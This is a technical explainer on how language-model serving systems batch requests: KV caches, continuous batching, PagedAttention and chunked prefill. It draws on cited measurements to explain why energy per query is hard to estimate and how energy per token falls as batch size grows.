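# Request batching in language model serving and the energy cost of a query

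## How a language model answers a request and how the energy is counted

Request batching means running many users' requests through a language model at the same time, so that they share the hardware and the electricity it draws. Large chat services depend on it, but it makes the energy cost of a single question hard to state, because a power meter measures the whole machine, which may be processing dozens of questions at once. Published estimates for similar AI tasks differ by a factor of ten. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to disagreement about which equipment to count. Estimators also disagree about how many questions share the equipment.

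A large language model is a neural network with billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which stay fixed after training. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the servers that run the model, graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, called accelerators, do the arithmetic. Each accelerator has its own fast memory beside the processor.

### Prefill and decode

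Suppose a user sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens and gets an answer of 500. In the prefill phase, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel in a single pass, called a step, and produces the first token of the answer. In the decode phase, it generates the remaining 499 tokens one per step, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Between steps the server keeps a store of intermediate results called the KV cache. In every layer of the network, an operation called attention relates the newest token to all the earlier ones. It uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a "key" and a "value" (hence KV), which do not change once the model has computed them. Prefill fills the cache for the prompt, and each decode step adds one more entry. Without the cache, the server would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. According to *All About Transformer Inference*,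 a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, the attention work for an answer of n tokens would then grow with the cube of n, rather than with the square as it does with the cache.

The price is memory. The size of one request's cache is

2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention operation. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the cache at 537 MB for a text of about 4,000 tokens, against 16 GB for the weights. At 128,000 tokens, more than that model accepts, the same formula gives 17.2 GB, and the cache would outweigh the model.

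A decode step also needs the weights themselves, all of them, since the new token has to pass through every layer. They sit in the GPU's main memory because the small, very fast memory on the processor itself cannot hold 16 GB. The processor loads one layer's weights, uses them and overwrites them with the next layer's, so the following step has to fetch everything again. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, checked this with hardware counters on NVIDIA GPUs. For three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters they compared the bytes that a decode step actually read with a simple sum: one full copy of the weights, plus the cache of each request in the step. The two differed by less than 0.2% on average. So a step reads the weights once whether it serves four requests or sixteen, while every request brings a cache of its own. (This holds for dense models,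 which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network.)

### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

Work is memory-bound when data movement limits its speed and compute-bound when arithmetic does. Which applies depends on the work's arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs per byte it fetches.

How To Scale Your Model gives the calculation for Google's TPU v5e accelerator. The chip can do about 197 trillion operations a second and fetch about 820 billion bytes a second, so it needs about 240 operations per byte to stay busy. When B tokens pass through a matrix of weights, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2B operations, and at the usual precision each weight occupies 2 bytes. The pass therefore does B operations per byte. Prefill for a 1,000-token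 prompt does 1,000 operations per byte, so it is compute-bound. Decoding a single request processes one token per step and does one operation per byte, so nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity is unused while the weights arrive. Adding requests to the step raises the ratio for the weights, but attention stays near one operation per byte at any batch size because each added request has its own cache to read.

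The labels are approximate. In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) ran models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, with prompts of 200 to 4,000 tokens. The smallest models were memory-bound over most of that range, even in prefill. Decode at small batch sizes was memory-bound for every model.

Memory speed explains only part of the delay in a memory-bound decode step. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, a study of single requests, Chen (2026) calculated that an H100 should need about 3.9 milliseconds to read the 13 GB required for one decode step of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B. The step took 14.8 milliseconds. Chen traced part of the gap to the time the server's CPU spends launching thousands of small jobs on the GPU. Recording those launches once and replaying them made the H100 about 1.26 times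 as fast but barely helped the L4, a much slower GPU that was already running close to its memory limit. The improved H100 step still took 11.8 milliseconds, three times the calculated read time, so launch overhead does not explain the whole gap. For energy, the cause of the delay matters less than the fact that the arithmetic units sit idle for most of the step.

### Power, energy and speed

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. One watt for one second is a joule, and one watt for one hour is a watt-hour (Wh), or 3,600 joules. A common estimate for a chatbot query is 0.3 Wh, or 1,080 joules. A GPU running at 700 watts uses that much energy in about a second and a half.

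The energy each phase uses depends on its duration as well as its power. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as drawing high power for a short time and decode as drawing less power over many steps. For most requests, decode uses more energy than prefill. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, found that decode dominated the total except when answers were very short, such as when a model only sorts texts into categories.

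A chip draws static power whether or not it is doing useful work, and dynamic power that rises and falls with its activity. Delavande and colleagues put the idle draw of an H100 at around 120 watts. Over Chen's 14.8-millisecond step, that comes to about 1.8 joules before any dynamic power, and if the step produces only one token, all of that energy is counted toward it. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured 46 generative models on two generations of NVIDIA GPU, treats static power drawn while the chip waits as waste. The chip may be waiting for slow memory or for a slow component elsewhere in the server. With some models that accept video, for example, the GPU sat idle at times because the CPU could not prepare the frames fast enough.

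Speed also has two measures. Throughput is the number of tokens the server produces per second across all requests. Inter-token latency is the time one user waits between successive tokens of an answer. When the server handles a single request, each is the inverse of the other, so 14.8 milliseconds per token is about 67 tokens per second. This no longer holds when a step serves several requests. How To Scale Your Model has an exercise with a 30-billion-parameter model on sixteen TPU v5e chips, where each request has a context of 8,192 tokens. A step for 4 requests takes at least 2.5 milliseconds, and a step for 256 takes roughly 21. Each user in the larger batch waits about eight times as long for the next token, but the server produces nearly eight times as many tokens per second.

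### What the meter covers

An energy figure also depends on its measurement boundary, meaning the equipment it covers. There are four boundaries, and each wider one includes everything in the one before it. Elsworth and colleagues measured energy use at all four for text prompts to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025.

| Boundary | What it adds | Share of the total in Elsworth and colleagues (rounded) |
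|---|---|---|
| GPU or other accelerator | The chips that run the model | 58% |
| Server | The host machine's ordinary processor and main memory | 25% |
| Idle spare machines | Machines on standby for traffic peaks and failures | 10% |
| Data centre | Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 8% |

The full total is about 1.7 times the figure for the accelerators alone. Google's paper also reports a larger factor of 2.4, but the lower figure in that comparison both counts only accelerators and covers only the most efficient tenth of data centres. None of these figures includes the energy used by model training, the internet connection or the user's own device.

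The industry's standard measure for the outermost layer is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing adds 0.2 kilowatt-hours of overhead. The Green Grid, an industry body, introduced the measure in 2007. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 among the operators who answered, and 1.3 or better as routine for new buildings in favourable climates. Google's company web page *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives a PUE of 1.09 for its whole fleet in 2025. For the same server energy, the average surveyed data centre therefore uses almost 40% more energy in total than Google's.

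PUE does not measure how well the computers are used. An idle server still counts as computing equipment, so a hall full of GPUs that draw static power but serve no requests could have an excellent PUE. This is why the energy count needs a separate layer for idle spare machines.

### From the machine to the query

Energy per token is the energy a server uses over some period divided by the number of output tokens it produces in that period. Energy per query is the energy one complete request uses, usually estimated by multiplying energy per token by the number of tokens in the answer. Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token for the model Qwen 3 32B in ordinary conversation, with the server set to the largest batch size they ran. The average answer had 627 tokens, so the estimate is about 95 joules, or 0.026 Wh, per query for the GPU alone.

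Energy per token depends on how prefill is counted. Niu and colleagues did not measure energy during prefill, so their joules per token cover only decode. Chung and colleagues divided all the GPU energy used in a busy period by the number of tokens generated in it, so their figure also includes the energy used to process prompts. By this method, a longer answer can have a lower energy per token because the prompt's energy is spread over more tokens, even though the request uses more energy in total. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, a 2026 paper, keeps energy per token and energy per request separate for this reason.

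Both definitions start from a machine's energy consumption, but neither specifies how to divide it among the requests that ran on the machine together. Elsworth and colleagues metered the machines assigned to each model for a day or more and divided the energy by the number of prompts. This gives the right total, but it assigns every prompt to a given model an equal share, whether the prompt asked for a single word or a long essay. Their figure for the "median prompt" is therefore also an average for a whole model. They ranked the models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the prompt in the middle of the ranking, and reported that model's average.

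Someone outside the company doesn't know how many prompts to divide the energy by. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a GPU draws 700 watts and an answer takes ten seconds to arrive. If the request had the GPU to itself, it used 7,000 joules, or 1.9 Wh. If fifty requests shared those ten seconds equally, each used 140 joules, or 0.04 Wh. The measured power and time are the same in both cases in this example. On a real server, a fuller batch also raises the power draw and slows each step, which gives an outsider an ambiguous clue about the batch size. Any outside estimate for a single query therefore depends on an assumption about how many requests shared the GPU. An estimator can run a model at the batch sizes a commercial service would plausibly use, run it for one request at a time, or work backwards from the speed at which a closed service delivers its tokens. The true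 number of requests sharing the GPU changes from one step to the next, because modern serving software lets requests join and leave the batch as it runs.

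## How serving systems run many requests at once

Static batching is the simplest way to share a GPU. The server collects a group of requests, runs prefill for all of them, and decodes until every answer is complete before it admits new requests. This wastes much of the hardware's time on padding and on requests that have already finished.

### Padding and finished requests

GPU software stores a static batch as a rectangular table with one row per request, and fills the shorter rows with dummy tokens, known as padding, so that all rows have the same length. If a batch has one prompt of 1,000 tokens and three of 100, the table has 4,000 cells, but only 1,300 hold text. Prefill does the arithmetic for all 4,000. Delavande and colleagues found that with Llama 3.1 8B, the energy prefill used per real prompt token rose steadily as the batch grew. When they also counted the padding tokens, the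 energy per token stayed constant, so padding explains the rise.

Batching also wastes capacity when some answers end before others. Suppose a server batches four requests whose answers are 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens long. The batch runs until the longest answer ends, which takes 16 steps including prefill. In that time it could produce 4 × 16 = 64 tokens, but the answers contain only 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30, or 47%. From the ninth step onward, the server reads all the model's weights at each step to produce a single token.

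The filled share is the average answer length divided by the longest, here 7.5 / 16, so one very long answer among many short ones leaves most places empty. If the average is 200 tokens and the longest answer is 2,000, nine places in ten stay empty. A bigger batch is more likely to contain such an answer. Some software drops finished requests from the batch, as Hugging Face's Transformers library did in Delavande and colleagues' tests. This avoids computing useless tokens, but other requests still can't use the empty places.

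Users also wait longer, because a request that arrives just after the batch has started must wait for all 16 steps to finish. Walia (2026) points out in *Continuous Batching Improves Your P50 and Can Wreck Your P99*, a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean, that the longest answer also limits the server's capacity, since the server can finish only one batch in the time that answer takes. If requests arrive faster than the server can finish them, the queue grows without limit.

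### Changing the batch at every step

Continuous batching lets requests join or leave the batch after each pass through the model. Yu and colleagues introduced this kind of scheduling for large language models in 2022 with the serving system Orca. When a request finishes, the system returns the response to the user at once, and a waiting request takes its place in the next pass.

This example uses the same four requests, A to D, and a batch with four slots. Eight more requests, E to L, wait in the queue, and their answer lengths repeat those of A to D in the same order. The example assumes that a new request's prefill can share a step with the decoding of the others, which Orca allows.

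| Slot | Requests it serves, with their steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | A (1–2), E (3–4), F (5–8), H (from 9, unfinished) |
| 2 | B (1–4), G (5–12), K (from 13, unfinished) |
| 3 | C (1–8), I (9–10), J (11–14), L (from 15, unfinished) |
| 4 | D (1–16) |

With continuous batching, all 64 places hold a token. Nine requests finish in these 16 steps and three more are under way, whereas static batching finished four.

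The batch stays full only while requests are waiting, though. If only E to H are waiting, H is the last to join, at step 9. After that the slots empty one by one, and H produces its last eight tokens alone. The eight requests take 24 steps, compared with 32 under static batching, and fill 60 of 96 places, or 63%.

Measured gains can be much larger than in this small example. Walia cites the Orca paper, which reports up to 36.9 times the throughput of earlier systems, and a later benchmark in which the company Anyscale measured up to 23 times the throughput of basic serving set-ups. The gain depends on the baseline and on how much the answer lengths vary, so a workload whose answers were all equally long would gain much less.

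### How requests of different lengths share a step

A request that joins a running batch has a whole prompt to process, while the others need only one token each. This would require more padding than before if the batch were a rectangular table. Hugging Face's explanatory post *Continuous batching* (2025) gives an example with a batch of eight, where seven requests are decoding and the new one has a prompt of 100 tokens. Each of the seven rows needs 99 padding tokens, so the batch has 693 padding tokens and only 107 real ones.

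To solve this, the server joins the tokens of all the requests end to end, so the step processes a single row of 107 tokens instead of a rectangle. This works because most of the network handles each token separately, multiplying its numbers by the weights in the same way regardless of which request the token came from. Only attention relates tokens to one another, so there the software applies a mask, a table of yes-or-no entries that blocks attention between tokens from different requests.

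Production servers reach the same result with specialized GPU routines that read each request's own KV cache. Delavande and colleagues report that Hugging Face's serving software, Text Generation Inference, runs the weight multiplications for all active requests together, while its attention routine groups their memory reads. This division is consistent with the byte counts of Niu and colleagues.

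### The scheduler's loop

The scheduler is the part of the server that decides which requests enter each step. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the scheduler in one version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, to the following short loop.

1. Admit: the scheduler takes requests from the queue in order of arrival for as long as the GPU has memory for their caches.
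2. Prefill: if it admitted any, the next step processes their prompts and yields the first token of each answer.
3. Decode: if it admitted none, the next step adds one token to every running answer.
4. Release: the scheduler removes each request whose answer has ended, frees its cache and returns to the queue.

An answer ends when the model produces a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. The scheduler cannot predict when this will happen, so it checks after every step whether the answer has ended.

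Orca's loop can combine prompts and running answers in the same step, whereas vLLM at that time processed only one or the other in each step. Both systems prioritized prefill and admitted new requests as soon as memory allowed. Early admission puts more requests in the decode steps that follow, which raises throughput.

Deciding how many requests to admit takes judgement, because each request's cache keeps growing after admission. According to Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture*, the scheduler in the company's Transformers library limits both the number of tokens each step may process and the amount of cache it may read. When less than 20% of the cache is free, the scheduler holds back new prompts and leaves the remaining space for the running answers.

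### vLLM and the memory problem

GPU memory limits how many requests even a perfect scheduler can admit. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) profiled the serving systems of the time in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced vLLM. They found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the memory these systems set aside for KV caches held data for actual tokens.

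The cause was how the systems reserved memory. Most deep-learning software expects a block of data to occupy one unbroken stretch of memory, so the systems stored each request's cache that way. They could not predict the length of an answer, so they reserved enough space for the longest text the request might reach. Kwon and colleagues give the example of OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Its cache takes about 800 kB per token, and its texts can run to 2,048 tokens, so one request could need 1.6 GB. On a GPU with 40 GB of memory, the weights took 26 GB and 12 GB was available for caches, enough for about 15,700 tokens, or seven full-length reservations. A request that ended after 200 tokens took up as much space as one that used all 2,048.

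Some of the wasted space was reserved for tokens the model had not yet written. It would be used later, but no other request could use it in the meantime. Some was reserved past the end of the answer and was never used. Reservations of different sizes also left gaps between them that were too small for a new request.

#### Blocks and block tables

Kwon and colleagues borrowed their solution from operating systems, which give programs memory in small pages of equal size. Their method, PagedAttention, cuts each request's cache into blocks that hold a fixed number of tokens and can lie anywhere in GPU memory. For each request, the server keeps a block table that records where each block is and how full it is.

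In the paper's example, each block holds four tokens and the prompt has seven. Prefill puts the first four tokens in one block and the other three in a second. The table lists these as blocks 7 and 1 in the GPU's memory, since they need not be adjacent. The first decode step writes its entry in the one remaining space. At the next step both blocks are full, so the server picks any free block, here number 3, and adds it to the table. The attention routine uses the table to read the blocks in the order of the text.

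A request now wastes only the unfilled part of its last block, which is at most 15 tokens with the 16-token blocks that vLLM adopted. Because all blocks are the same size, any free block can be used for any request, so unusable gaps cannot form.

The scattered blocks make the attention routine 20–26% slower than that of FasterTransformer, NVIDIA's highly optimised inference engine. Attention is only part of a step, and Kwon and colleagues considered the slowdown small next to the gain from larger batches. Block size is also a compromise, because very small blocks make poor use of the GPU's parallel hardware and large ones waste memory. Blocks of 16 to 128 tokens worked best for long conversations. For short exchanges, 16 and 32 worked well, but larger blocks were much slower because whole requests were shorter than a block.

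#### Sharing blocks

Block tables also let requests share memory. If a user asks for several answers to one prompt, the tables of all the answers can point to the same prompt blocks. The server counts how many tables point to each block and frees the block when none do. When one answer has to write in a shared block, the server first copies the block for that answer.

With short instruction prompts, sharing saved 6–10% of the cache blocks when the system generated several independent answers per prompt, and 38–55% when it used beam search. Beam search saved more because it repeatedly branches new candidates from the best answers so far, so the candidates have much of their text in common. With prompts and answers from longer conversations, the savings were 16–31% for independent answers and 44–66% for beam search.

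Different users' requests can also share blocks if their prompts begin with the same text, such as a service operator's fixed instructions. The server stores the cache for the shared text once and skips its prefill for later requests. In a translation test, vLLM had 1.67 times the throughput of an Orca-style system without sharing when the shared text was 80 tokens long, and 3.58 times when it was 341 tokens long.

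#### When memory runs out

Since vLLM reserves no space for future tokens, the running answers can outgrow the cache. The server then has to preempt a request, pausing it and taking its blocks. The 2023 version served requests in order of arrival and preempted the most recent arrivals first. It always took all of a request's blocks, since the request's next step would need them all.

So that it can resume the request later, the server could copy the blocks to the host machine's main memory and then copy them back, or it could discard them and recompute them. Recomputing is fairly quick because the server appends the tokens written so far to the original prompt, and a single prefill pass over the combined text rebuilds a cache that had taken hundreds of decode steps to grow. With blocks of 16 to 64 tokens, the two methods performed about equally well. With either method, the user sees the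 answer stop for a while.

#### The 2023 experiments

Kwon and colleagues tested vLLM on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, using OPT models with 13, 66 and 175 billion parameters and a LLaMA model with 13 billion. They took prompt and answer lengths from two public datasets: ShareGPT, which contains users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, whose texts are much shorter. Requests arrived at random moments at a set average rate. They raised that rate until latency rose sharply, which happens when the queue starts to grow without limit.

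Orca's code was not public, so the vLLM paper used its own versions for comparison. One received the true answer lengths in advance, which no real system could know, and another always reserved memory for the maximum of 2,048 tokens. The table shows how much more traffic vLLM could handle at similar latency on the ShareGPT lengths.

| Compared with | vLLM's request rate |
|---|---|
| Orca, with answer lengths known in advance | 1.7–2.7 times as high |
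| Orca, with the maximum length reserved | 2.7–8 times as high |
| FasterTransformer, with static batches | up to 22 times as high |

The gain came from larger batches. At two requests per second, vLLM had 2.2 times as many OPT-13B requests in progress as the version of Orca with perfect foresight, and 4.3 times as many as the version that reserved the maximum. The gain was smaller in one configuration, the 175-billion-parameter model on Alpaca. The eight GPUs had 264 GB left for caches and Alpaca's texts are short, so Orca could also run large batches, and computation rather than memory limited the speed.

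The rival systems have changed since 2023, and the Orca figures depend on guesses about how the original handled memory. The results still show that the same GPU and model can run at very different batch sizes under different software, which matters for energy estimates.

### How many requests fit on one GPU

The cache formula from the previous section gives the memory limit for a current model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper on the model family, gives the 8-billion-parameter version 32 layers and 8 key-value heads. According to *AQUA* (2025), a paper on compressing attention that used Llama 3.1 8B as its main test model, each head has 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for one token is

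2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

or about 131 kB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, of which vLLM uses 92% by default, or 73.6 GB. The weights take 16 GB, so a little under 60 GB is left. A round 60 GB holds about 458,000 tokens, which is 458 requests of 1,000 tokens or 46 requests of 10,000.

The length here includes both the prompt and the answer written so far. Requests in a running server are at different stages, so on average they need less memory than they would at their final length. If each request had a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, and their stages were evenly spread, the average length would be 750 tokens, and about 610 requests could run together. If the server instead reserved space for the longest text the model accepts, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, the same 60 GB would hold only three requests.

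Model design also strongly affects how many requests fit in memory. The older Llama 2 7B has as many layers but 32 key-value heads, so its cache takes 524 kB per token, four times as much. At that size, 60 GB could hold only 114 requests of 1,000 tokens. Engines let operators cap the number of requests in a batch and the number of tokens in a step, and either cap may stop new requests from joining the batch well before memory runs out.

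### Chunked prefill

Continuous batching can delay answers already in progress when a long prompt joins the batch, because the prompt's prefill can take far longer than a decode step. Agrawal and colleagues call this a generation stall. For Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, processing a prompt of 4,000 tokens took about 1,150 milliseconds, compared with about 200 for a decode step that served 32 requests. With the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B on two A100s, some stalls in vLLM lasted several seconds. Mixing prompts and answers in one step, as Orca does, does not prevent these delays, because the whole step lasts as long as it takes to process the prompt. In Agrawal and colleagues' measurements, such mixed steps raised inter-token latency by up to 28.3 times over decode-only steps.

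Static batching avoids these stalls because no request joins a batch midway. Walia imitated it on a vLLM server in 2026 by sending requests in groups of 16, each group only after the previous one had finished. The median wait for the first token was 196 milliseconds, compared with 24 under continuous batching at ten requests per second. But the longest pause within an answer was typically 53 milliseconds, compared with 130 under continuous batching. The grouped run had no fixed arrival rate, so the two runs differ in load as well as batching policy, and the exact ratio deserves little weight.

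Chunked prefill keeps most of the advantages of both. Agrawal and colleagues built it into Sarathi-Serve, a modified version of vLLM. The operator sets a token budget for each step. The scheduler first gives one token of the budget to each running answer, then uses the rest on any partly processed prompt, and only then on prompts from the queue. If a prompt doesn't fit, the scheduler splits it into chunks and processes them over several steps. With a budget of 512 tokens and 32 running answers, each step has room for 480 prompt tokens. A prompt of 7,059 tokens, the median in the dataset of scientific papers that Agrawal and colleagues used, would then take 15 steps, and all 32 answers would advance in each step.

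The added prompt tokens add little time because they use arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while a decode step waits on memory. When Mistral-7B ran on one A100, multiplying by the model's weights took nearly as long for one decode token as for 128 prompt tokens. Splitting prompts into chunks also slows prefill only slightly, because a chunk of around 512 tokens already keeps that GPU almost fully busy.

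Smaller chunks slow prefill because each chunk has to read the cache of all the chunks before it, and each step carries some fixed overhead. A chunk size that doesn't fit evenly into the tiles the GPU divides its work into can slow prefill more than either. In one case, prefill took 32% longer with a chunk size of 257 tokens than with 256.

Agrawal and colleagues compared capacity, the highest request rate at which a server still met its latency targets. Sarathi-Serve had 2.6 times the capacity of the vLLM of the time for Mistral-7B, up to 3.7 times for Yi-34B, and up to 5.6 times for Falcon-180B, which was spread over two machines. Part of the Falcon-180B gain came from a more even workload, because when machines hold different layers of a model, a long step on one leaves the next idle.

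The benefit of chunked prefill can be much smaller on a fast GPU with a small model. Walia served Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, a successor to the H100 with 141 GB of memory, with prompts of up to about 6,000 tokens. At ten requests per second, one answer in a hundred had a pause longer than 190 milliseconds with chunked prefill and 268 milliseconds without it. The median longest pause hardly changed, and at five requests per second the setting made no visible difference.

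According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, a small token budget of around 2,048 tokens reduces inter-token latency because each step processes fewer prompt tokens, while a larger budget shortens the wait for the first token because a long prompt needs fewer steps. For the highest throughput, the guide recommends more than 8,192 tokens, especially for small models on large GPUs.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

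Serving systems can also prevent stalls by running the two phases on different GPUs. One group of GPUs processes prompts and sends each finished cache to a second group, which writes the answers. Prompts and answers then never share a step, so new prompts can't interrupt running answers, and inter-token latency depends only on the decode batch.

The transfer adds a delay. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for a 10,000-token prompt is about 1.3 GB, which takes roughly a tenth of a second to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second network link. A machine that only decodes also has no prompt tokens to fill its idle arithmetic units, as chunked prefill does, so it needs a large batch to stay busy.

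*DistServe* (2024) describes a system of this type that cut the cost per query by a factor of up to 7.4 by serving more requests per GPU while still meeting its latency targets. The figure is for cost, not energy. A service with looser latency targets would have less reason to separate the phases.

### What current engines do by default

Continuous batching is now standard. BentoML, a company that sells model-serving software, lists vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, LMDeploy and Text Generation Inference among the engines that support it. Chunked prefill has become common more recently. vLLM's older *Performance and Tuning* guide describes it as an experimental feature that operators had to switch on. vLLM now enables it whenever possible and schedules all running answers before any prompt, the reverse of its 2023 order. When memory runs out, vLLM discards a request's cache and recomputes it later.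 It can instead copy caches to the host's main memory, but this option is off by default.

Other engines make similar choices. The default scheduler in Hugging Face's Transformers library also serves running answers first, then partly processed prompts, then new arrivals. It reuses the cache of shared prompt openings unless the operator turns this off or the model has a layer type that doesn't support it. If the cache fills up, the scheduler normally evicts the oldest active request, whereas the original vLLM evicted the newest. SGLang, another open-source engine, admits requests in order of arrival by default and can run prefill and decode on separate machines. LightLLM's *APIServer Parameter Details* lists a default chunk size of 4,096 tokens.

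Even with the default settings, a batch fills up only if enough requests are waiting. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs Across Benchmarks*, ran 86 versions of open models on vLLM with continuous batching, chunked prefill and reuse of shared prompt prefixes. They left vLLM's limit on batch size unchanged and kept 1.5 times that many requests open, so a new one was always ready when a place came free.

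## Why energy per token falls as the batch grows, and where the fall stops

A server with a constant backlog, like the one Yang and Armour ran, uses far less energy per token than it would handling one request at a time, mostly because a GPU's power rises slowly as its output grows.

### Power divided by throughput

A machine that draws P watts and produces T tokens per second uses P / T joules per token. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of GPUs, reports that with one request arriving per second, a whole server drew 1,185 watts and produced 401 tokens per second, or 2.96 joules per token. With sixteen arriving per second, it drew 1,375 watts and produced 1,494 tokens per second, or 0.92 joules per token. Throughput rose by a factor of 3.7 while power rose by 16%, so energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2.

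Throughput depends on the batch. Each decode step adds one token to every running answer, so a step that serves B requests in t seconds produces B / t tokens per second. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026), a paper on using GPUs to help steady the grid's voltage, builds its model of a server on the same relation. Energy per token is then

P × t / B,

which is the energy of the whole step divided by the number of tokens it yields. Adding requests lengthens the step and raises the power, so the step's energy grows too. Energy per token falls for as long as the step's energy grows more slowly than the batch.

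### What the requests in a step share

Part of a step takes the same energy whether the step serves one request or a hundred. The chip reads the weights once, and the CPU launches roughly the same number of jobs, because a bigger batch mostly makes each job larger. The requests also split the static power the chip draws during this shared work. But reading the KV caches and doing the arithmetic for the new tokens take more energy as the batch grows.

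If the shared part of the step takes a seconds and each request adds b seconds, the step takes a + b × B, and energy per token is

P × (a / B + b).

As the batch grows, a / B shrinks towards zero and b stays the same.

This example uses invented round numbers that resemble Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. The shared part of each step takes 5 milliseconds, close to the 4.8 milliseconds the chip needs to read the model's 15 GiB of weights at its memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. Each request adds 0.05 milliseconds, in which the chip can read 168 MB, the cache of a request about 1,300 tokens long.

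| Requests in the step | Step time | Power | Energy of the step | Throughput | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 ms | 300 W | 1.5 J | 198 tokens/s | 1.5 J |
| 64 | 8.2 ms | 600 W | 4.9 J | 7,800 tokens/s | 0.077 J |
| 256 | 17.8 ms | 650 W | 11.6 J | 14,400 tokens/s | 0.045 J |

Increasing the batch from 1 request to 64 cuts the energy per token almost twentyfold, but increasing it from 64 to 256 cuts it only by a further factor of 1.7. Each request adds 0.05 milliseconds of processing time, which uses 0.033 joules at 650 watts, so the energy per token cannot fall below that at any batch size.

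Power more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, which offsets part of the gain. Real chips behave similarly, partly because reading memory takes less power than arithmetic. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, metered an H100's memory separately and found that memory operations drew much less power than computation. Language models therefore ran well below the GPU's rated maximum power. Multiplying running time by the rated maximum overstates the energy, by a factor of 4.1 for the small model CodeGemma 2B on H100s.

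The toy case counts only the time spent reading memory. The shared part of a real step is longer, partly because of the launch overhead that Chen found in a single-request step of 14.8 milliseconds. Fernandez and colleagues found that recording and replaying the launches, as Chen did, helped most at small batch sizes, where launching is a larger share of the work. The technique brought a 25% improvement on the A100 and 3% on the A6000, a slower GPU.

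With 15 milliseconds of shared time instead of 5, a single request in the toy case would use 4.5 joules per token. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured 4.03 joules on an H100 serving Llama 3.1 8B one request at a time. With 64 requests, Verma's GPU drew 288 watts and used 0.091 joules per token. The formula gives 0.082 for that power and 15 milliseconds of shared time. The match is rough, and Verma's software and prompts differed from Chen's, but it suggests that reading the weights takes only part of the time a batch shares.

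Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured the shared energy use in prefill. They call the power a GPU draws with a model loaded but no work to do the floor. In their tests of Llama-3.2-1B on an H100, the floor accounted for 61% of the energy under the lightest load and 28% under the heaviest. One prompt of 512 tokens took 25.2 milliseconds and used 6.0 joules. Two such prompts together took 25.4 milliseconds and used 6.8 joules, so the second prompt added less than one joule. The advantage of batching shrank once the prompts were long enough to keep the chip busy. In a batch of eight, lengthening the prompts from 512 to 4,096 tokens reduced the prompt tokens processed per joule from 121 to 48.

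### Measured falls in energy per token

Yang and Armour measured the effect of batching on a server with eight H100s. They took seven configurations that they had already metered under saturated serving and served the same traffic again, one request at a time. The traffic came from a competition mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark, and they kept the prompt and answer lengths. After a warm-up, they metered each configuration for 256 seconds.

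With one request at a time, energy per token averaged 6.6 times its level under saturated serving, because throughput was 11 times lower but power was only 1.5 times lower. The eight GPUs drew 1.7 to 1.9 kilowatts for the mixture-of-experts models and 3.2 kilowatts for the one dense model, and produced between 71 and 190 tokens per second. The dense model, with 70 billion parameters, used 33 joules per token.

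The average covers a wide range, from 2.9 to 18.5 times across the fourteen pairs of configuration and benchmark. The sample is also narrow, since six of the seven configurations were three mixture-of-experts models, each run with and without extended reasoning. Yang and Armour present the result as a measure of how sensitive energy is to batching on one machine, and caution against reading it as a universal penalty.

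Chung and colleagues ran vLLM on H100s and the newer B200, raised the maximum batch size step by step, and counted energy only while the batch was at that maximum. Larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5, after which it levelled off. Verma found a much larger reduction. Across five model versions on one H100, going from one request to 64 cut energy per token by a factor of 32 to 47. For Qwen3-8B, energy per token fell from 4.70 joules with one request to 0.32 at a batch of 16 and 0.10 at 64. Verma measured energy over the whole call to the software, including the GPU's idle draw of about 69 watts, so any pause in the work added to the total.

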